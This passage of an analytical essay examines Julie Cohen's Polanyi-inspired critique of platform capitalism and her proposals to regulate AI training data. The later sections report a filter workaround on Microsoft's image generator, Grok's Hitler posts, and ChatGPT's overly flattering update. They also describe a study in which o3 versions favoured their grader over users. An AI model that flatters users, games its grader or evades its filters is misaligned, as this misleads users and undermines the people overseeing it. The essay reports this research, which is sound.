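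Neither reviewer questions the evidence much. Short was writing days after Musk left the government, and by November 2025 the head of the federal personnel office was saying that DOGE no longer existed as a centralized body. Its cuts and some of its staff remained, but the "durable realignment" Cohen expected looks less certain than it did in spring 2025. Her account of motives is also open to question. In Short's summary, many of these men follow effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and regard spending on immediate suffering as waste. Yet some of the movement's best-known donations have bought mosquito nets for people at risk of malaria. The argument about voting shares and infrastructure is sounder because it doesn't depend on what the owners believe.

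### Is the pattern too loose?

Polanyi's concepts can fit many histories, and scholars still disagree about what unites the different measures he counted as protective. Goodwin (2025), in *Radical (Re) Readings of Polanyi*, discusses a recent reading by Alcock in which the countermovement was never part of the socialist effort to move beyond capitalism. On this reading, unions and socialist parties joined it only to protect society by intervening in the market. If this is right, almost any regulation of platforms could count as a countermovement, and the term would be of little use in judging whether the regulation works.

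Cohen's best reply is that she uses the double movement as a metaphor and relies on legal detail for proof. The truth of her claims about contracts or trade secrets doesn't depend on Polanyi. But a metaphor gives no reason to expect a countermovement, and she never says what would make one "meaningful".

Alexander Peukert, a law professor in Frankfurt, relies on Polanyi more heavily. His *Fictitious Commodities* (2019) asks why intellectual property rights have kept growing in number and scope while attracting more opposition than other kinds of property. He finds a double movement throughout the history of these rights, with each expansion meeting resistance. There are many examples of resistance. The Netherlands abolished patents in 1869 and did without them for more than forty years, and in 2012 the European Parliament rejected an anti-counterfeiting treaty after protests across Europe.

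If Peukert is right, the countermovement in this field has been present all along, so it makes little sense to wait for it as a later stage. Cohen can answer that Peukert is describing formal rights, and that the largest platforms depend much more on de facto property. Opponents of intellectual property could win every dispute in his history without Google losing its store of user data. Their victories might even help Google, which has often argued for broader freedom to copy other people's work.

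Palumbo (2020), in *Knowledge as a fictitious commodity*, applies Polanyi's category to the digital economy differently, arguing that markets wrongly treat knowledge as produced for sale. This has an advantage over Cohen's version because it keeps Polanyi's explanation of the harm. If people develop knowledge by sharing it, a market that makes them pay for each use may damage the process that creates it. But much knowledge doesn't fit the definition of a fictitious commodity. A software company, for example, writes code to license it, so the code is an ordinary commodity in Polanyi's sense.

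Cohen's framework avoids this difficulty because it draws no line between genuine and fictitious commodities. It also covers data that the word "knowledge" describes poorly, such as a driver's location or a guess about what a shopper will pay. She is concerned with what companies can do to people with such data, which does not depend on why anyone first produced it.

### Can anyone enclose something that copying doesn't use up?

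When a lord fenced a common, the villagers' cows could no longer graze there, but a company that records someone's route to work takes nothing that person had before. Other companies could also record the same route. Economists call goods like this information nonrival, and the usual argument for fencing land, that shared pasture gets overgrazed, does not apply to them. The legal scholar James Boyle acknowledged this difference in 2003, when he described the expansion of intellectual property as a "second enclosure movement".

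Aufderheide raises a related doubt about Cohen's comparison of personal data to the public domain. A cartoon character in the public domain, such as Felix the Cat, stays available however many people print him on T-shirts. Many companies can collect data about a moment in someone's life as it happens, but afterward a newcomer has to get the data from whoever recorded them. She concludes that this public domain is only temporary.

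Her objection partly supports the comparison with enclosure. A company cannot go back and record last year's searches, so control of the existing records shuts out competitors even though copying them would cost almost nothing. Cohen's argument depends only on this power to exclude, not on the resource running out. Cohen can also argue that the harm comes later, when companies use the records to steer or charge the people in them.

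The comparison is weaker on dispossession. Enclosure took a means of support from villagers, but few people ever lived off the data that platforms now collect. A shop owner whose customers have moved to Amazon, and who must accept its terms to reach them, is closer to the villagers' position. That loss comes from the shift from markets to platforms.

### Has the countermovement already arrived?

"Where's the double movement? Not here," Aufderheide wrote of the book in 2019. She thought the book too bleak even then, because governments could still act and surveillance worked less well than its critics feared. There is more evidence of a countermovement now. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which has applied since 2023, places special duties on the largest platforms, and in April 2025 the Commission used it to fine Meta €200 million over the choice it gave users between personalized ads and a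 paid subscription. A separate directive, which comes close to a factory law for the gig economy, gave member states until December 2, 2026 to make it easier for platform workers to claim employee status and to limit how algorithms are used to manage them.

Cohen's texts suggest a skeptical answer. European law has restricted what platform companies may do, but they still own the infrastructure, and their founders still control them. She would have to grant that the directive on platform work addresses a collective harm, and that it came from the kind of ordinary legislation that her account of captured regulators makes seem unlikely. Whether the directive counts as meaningful will depend on enforcement, which has only just begun.

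Even a successful countermovement might not last. Palumbo and Scott (2019), in *Polanyi's double movement and the making of the "knowledge economy"*, read Polanyi as describing a recurring cycle that never reaches a stable settlement. They argue that protective measures create strains of their own, and that the resulting crisis sets off a new push for markets. Europe may already be showing signs of this cycle. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to narrow the legal definition of personal data and delay parts of its law on artificial intelligence, citing the burden on business.

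## What does Cohen's work ask of those who govern AI?

Most rules for governing AI concern models and how people use them. In *Public Utility for What?*, published in the 2026 symposium issue of the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, Cohen argues that regulators should start earlier, with the datasets companies use to train the models. She traces some of the most persistent faults of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video on request) to how platforms collect and arrange data.

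The article does not mention Polanyi, and its historical comparisons are to electricity and water. But it relies on the same analysis of informational capitalism as Cohen's 2019 book, so it is reasonable to infer a link to her neo-Polanyian account. On that reading, the free raw material that platforms gathered to sell advertising has become an input for another industry.

### Datasets as infrastructure

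Cohen calls a dataset a datastructure when it is so large and widely relied on that it works as infrastructure. Infrastructure supports and shapes other activities, and people tend to notice it only when it fails. A dataset can work this way because someone has decided what to include, how to label it and which records to connect.

Platforms build datastructures partly through other companies' apps. A developer who wants a map, a login button or advertising can install a software kit from a platform. The kit sends data about the app's users to the platform, which adds the data to its profiles and sends back content chosen to match. Control of such data can reach further than control of physical infrastructure, because a company with good mapping data can redirect drivers across a whole city, while a road's owner controls traffic only on that road. Amazon and Alibaba hold so much data on orders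 and deliveries that operators of warehouses and transport fleets have been reorganizing around it.

AI companies train their models on material from the open internet, much of it from platforms. Cohen expects the training datasets to influence what a society knows as people turn to chatbots for news, health information and help with writing.

### How attention becomes error

Cohen starts with how platforms earn money. They depend on free content that holds people's attention, so they record which posts do this and show similar ones more often. Users and advertisers respond by producing more of the same. The result is a poor sample of human expression, with a great deal of paid promotion, some of it disguised as reviews or news, and a growing amount of AI-generated text.

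A developer then trains a model on this material. Training software breaks the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and adjusts the model to predict them. The model picks up statistical patterns of wording and style in the process. Cohen argues that the platforms' choices affect those patterns by determining which kinds of content people make and how often each kind appears. A model could therefore pick up habits suited to holding attention even if each post is harmless on its own.

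Cohen calls the first resulting fault "simulation", which means presenting invented information as fact. She avoids the usual word, "hallucination", because she thinks it wrongly implies that a model perceives things. The second is "sociopathy", or output that is amoral or antisocial by prevailing standards. She prefers this to "misalignment", which makes a problem with social causes sound purely technical. But "sociopathy" refers to a human personality disorder, so it is hardly less anthropomorphic than "hallucination".

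Cohen grants that any generative model will sometimes invent things, and that people will keep disagreeing about which values its output should reflect. But she argues that the risks are much greater when the training material comes from systems built to spread conspiracy theories and public shaming.

### Where current approaches stop

One popular proposal is to publish a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, so that outsiders can look for faults. Meta was the most prominent advocate of this when Cohen wrote, but it kept the details of its datasets secret, so outsiders could examine the model without learning what data it was trained on.

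Alignment by fine-tuning means giving a trained model further training to improve its behavior. Cohen compares this to content moderation, in which a platform removes harmful posts while its ranking system keeps promoting similar ones. She would keep fine-tuning but not make it the center of regulation. China already does part of the work before fine-tuning, by encouraging training datasets that reflect "core socialist values". The political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts have found that a model trained without forbidden speech may fail to recognize it, so censors sometimes need Western data. Cohen concludes that democracies have to separate the quality of data from control over what people may say.

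Risk assessment also comes too late for Cohen's purposes. Regulators test a model's output or classify its uses by risk, but they have no agreed way to measure the effects of training on data organized around engagement. Methods based on past events also tend to miss rare, system-wide failures.

Accelerationists, by contrast, expect the faults to disappear as companies add data, computing power and energy. Developers who run short of human writing can generate synthetic data, but Cohen expects this data to repeat the patterns in the existing datasets. Some researchers have found that models trained repeatedly on model output eventually produce nonsense, though others think developers can easily avoid this. Cohen writes that more power and data are "virtually certain" to worsen both faults as long as developers neglect the quality of datastructures.

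### Why public utility law is not enough

Twentieth-century public utility law gave electricity and water companies a secure return and required them to serve customers on fair terms. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, two American law professors, have proposed related tools for AI, including rules on access and limits on owning several layers of the industry. Cohen supports wider access to data centers and computing power, but she objects that utility law mostly lets companies choose their own inputs.

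A power company can charge fair rates while burning coal, and a city can supply every household while emptying an aquifer. In the United States, limits on power plants' pollution came from environmental law. Some utilities later resisted cleaner systems because the existing rules guaranteed them cheap inputs. By this reasoning, giving every AI company equal access to today's datasets would increase competition but also spread the faults in those datasets more widely.

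Cohen applies the same test to a proposal by K. Sabeel Rahman and Zephyr Teachout to ban advertising based on people's behavior. She favors the ban for other reasons, but companies could still collect behavioral data and train models on it.

### What Cohen proposes

Cohen's first remedy is to require companies to disclose where their training data came from and how developers organized them. She starts from *Datasheets for Datasets*, in which Timnit Gebru and colleagues adapted the specification sheets that accompany electronic components. Companies would not have to publish the data, which weakens the argument that disclosure would violate privacy. Cohen wants regulators to enforce the requirement because private auditors and rating agencies failed to prevent dishonesty in financial markets.

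The European Union has gone part of the way. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The official template asks large developers to list the top 10 percent of internet domains they scraped, by amount of content, and to say whether they used synthetic data or data from their own users. The Act lets the European Commission fine developers from August 2026, and gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. Such a summary can show that a model was trained on posts from a social network, but not how the network's ranking system had shaped those posts.

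California has required a shorter public summary since January 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it takes trade secrets and compels speech. Kapczynski had expected companies to make these constitutional arguments against disclosure.

Cohen's second remedy restricts which data can enter the supply chain. It covers data generated by and about patterns of engagement, data derived from paid promotion, and data from coordinated inauthentic activity, such as networks of fake accounts posing as independent people. She models it on the law for chemicals that are hazardous in any amount, which regulators remove at the point where manufacturers introduce them. She also wants regulators to supervise the use of synthetic data.

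Cohen's proposal would be hard to put into practice. Inspectors can identify a banned chemical by its composition, but an undisclosed advertisement may look like any other review. Engagement can also be a sign of quality. In 2019, OpenAI built the training set for GPT-2 from web pages linked in Reddit posts that had received a score of at least three from other users, because it wanted evidence that a person had found each page worthwhile. Regulators would need to distinguish such data from data that simply reward outrage, and Cohen does not explain how.

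Her third remedy would directly limit the scale of data collection and energy use, and would provide federal grants for research on smaller, carefully chosen datasets and on methods that need less computing. Government agencies would stop buying AI that depends on distortive or wasteful data practices. She doubts higher prices would be enough, because the richest companies can pay them, and Bitcoin miners have evaded controls by moving abroad or hijacking other people's computers. She does not say how much data or energy would be excessive.

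The last remedy is for public institutions to maintain their own datasets. Cohen builds on the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, who argued in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that data about one person allow companies to draw conclusions about others who resemble them. Individual consent cannot settle whether such a use is fair, because it affects people who were never asked. Viljoen therefore favors collective decisions about data, including public trusts that would manage them for common purposes. Elettra Bietti's *Data Is Infrastructure* (2025), which Cohen also cites, likewise treats data as a shared resource that needs its own governance. Cohen suggests libraries as a model because they have long organized information for public use. She offers this as a direction for research and leaves the design of a public dataset open.

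### Copyright, privacy and free speech

Copyright owners want AI companies to pay for training material. Cohen doubts that this would improve the material, since advertising and angry posts are copyrighted too. Google's 2024 agreement to pay Reddit for access to its users' posts shows how a license can give an AI company more platform content. Stricter privacy law would only partly help, because training sets also contain much that is not personal data.

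Solow-Niederman (2026), in *AI and Doctrinal Collapse*, examines how companies use copyright and privacy law against each other. OpenAI has defended its training as fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission, by stressing that the material was publicly available. Calling the material public also weakens privacy claims, because American law gives little protection to information people have exposed in public. Yet when authors sued the company in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, it resisted handing over a training dataset, arguing that the dataset was proprietary.

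These positions are technically consistent, because trade secret law can protect a compilation of entirely public items whose selection may be valuable. But under OpenAI's arguments, outsiders still cannot check which public material it took. Solow-Niederman also describes two ways companies get around the rules. They "buy" data from other businesses without involving the people the data describe, or they "ask" their own users for broad permission in standard terms, which is a version of the access-for-data bargain. Both methods favor companies that already have money or users.

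Her account fits Cohen's earlier description of free inputs and owned outputs, but she proposes a different remedy. She wants courts and lawmakers to recognize when the two fields of law conflict, and she borrows methods that lawyers use when the laws of different places apply to one dispute. That would make companies' legal positions more consistent but would not change what their models learn, which is Cohen's main concern.

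As of early December 2026, American courts had not settled whether training a generative model is fair use. Developers won two rulings in June 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that each depended on its own facts. In *Bartz*, the judge considered the training separately from Anthropic's library of pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims.

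The first appellate ruling on AI training came on September 29, 2026, as reported in Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had used material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of legal points, to develop a competing search tool. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Copyright owners still see a warning for AI companies, as the title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, shows. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the court for damaging fair use.

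A larger case is pending in Manhattan, where authors and newspapers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that both sides have asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. The federal government supports fair use, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), and so does the American Library Association. The association's position is awkward for Cohen because libraries are her example of institutions that handle information well. Libraries have reason to worry that strict copyright would limit their work. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took a middle position, arguing that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably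 was not.

Judge Stein's decision will affect who gets paid, but neither outcome would require developers to choose better data. A rule that did would face a First Amendment challenge. Cohen sets this objection aside in a footnote, saying that it should not be serious when the government is regulating economic activity. American courts may well disagree. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions for use in marketing. Cohen's second remedy, a ban on training with promotional content, is more exposed to such a challenge than the others because it would also single out one kind of speech.

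### Does the evidence fit the diagnosis?

Cohen argues from examples rather than experiments, and some of her examples have other explanations. One is a scene of SpongeBob SquarePants flying a plane into the twin towers. Users got such scenes from Microsoft's image generator by wording their requests to get around its filters. Another is the praise of Hitler that xAI's chatbot Grok posted in July 2025. xAI blamed new instructions that made the bot echo the posts it was answering. Those posts came from X, so the platform did contribute, but better training data would not have stopped the bot from echoing them.

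*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* (Xing et al., 2025) provides better support. Xing and colleagues gave four small language models further training on posts from X, comparing short, highly popular posts with longer, less popular ones. As the share of popular posts rose from zero to 100 percent, one model's score on a reasoning test fell from 74.9 to 57.2. Safety also declined, and later training on clean data did not fully repair the damage. Popularity predicted some of the harm better than length did, which is close to what Cohen's theory implies. But commercial developers filter their data and mix them with other sources such as books and code, so the effect on their models is probably smaller.

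Removing all bad material from training data may have a drawback. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained small models on ordinary web text mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. Some exposure made toxic language easier to suppress afterward, apparently because the models represented it more distinctly. This result counts against treating such content like a chemical that is dangerous in any amount, and in favor of the fine-tuning that Cohen considers secondary.

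Her explanation of invented facts is weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explains them without reference to engagement-driven platforms. It argues that models would make errors even if their training data contained none. If a person's birthday appears only once in the data, for example, a model has no pattern to infer it from. Standard tests then add to the problem by giving credit for a lucky guess but none for answering "I don't know."

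Factual errors have also not risen steadily as models have become more capable. On an OpenAI test about public figures, its o3 model gave invented answers 33 percent of the time in April 2025, compared with 16 percent for the earlier o1. That August, OpenAI reported that when GPT-5 reasoned before answering, its responses were about 80 percent less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. The tests differ, so the results do not form a single trend, but they are hard to reconcile with Cohen's "virtually certain" prediction. Cohen could reply that her prediction applies only while developers neglect data quality, but this would make it harder to refute, because any improvement could then be credited to better data.

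Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well, can also create faults by itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues compared versions of o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader wanted. Since all the versions came from the same run, differences in the web data cannot explain the change.

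Engagement data still matter, because they can also enter through reinforcement learning. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, and said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. Cohen's restriction on engagement data could cover such ratings, but a regulator who looked only at scraped web pages would miss them. Her disclosure rule would therefore need to cover how developers reward their models as well as what they collect.

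The evidence on scale is more mixed. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in models' abilities. This supports Cohen's suggestion that progress need not depend on ever more data, but undercuts her description of the industry's approach as brute force heading for failure. It also complicates her third remedy. A cap could slow companies down, since Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, but a company could stay under a limit on data or energy and keep building more capable models by improving its algorithms.
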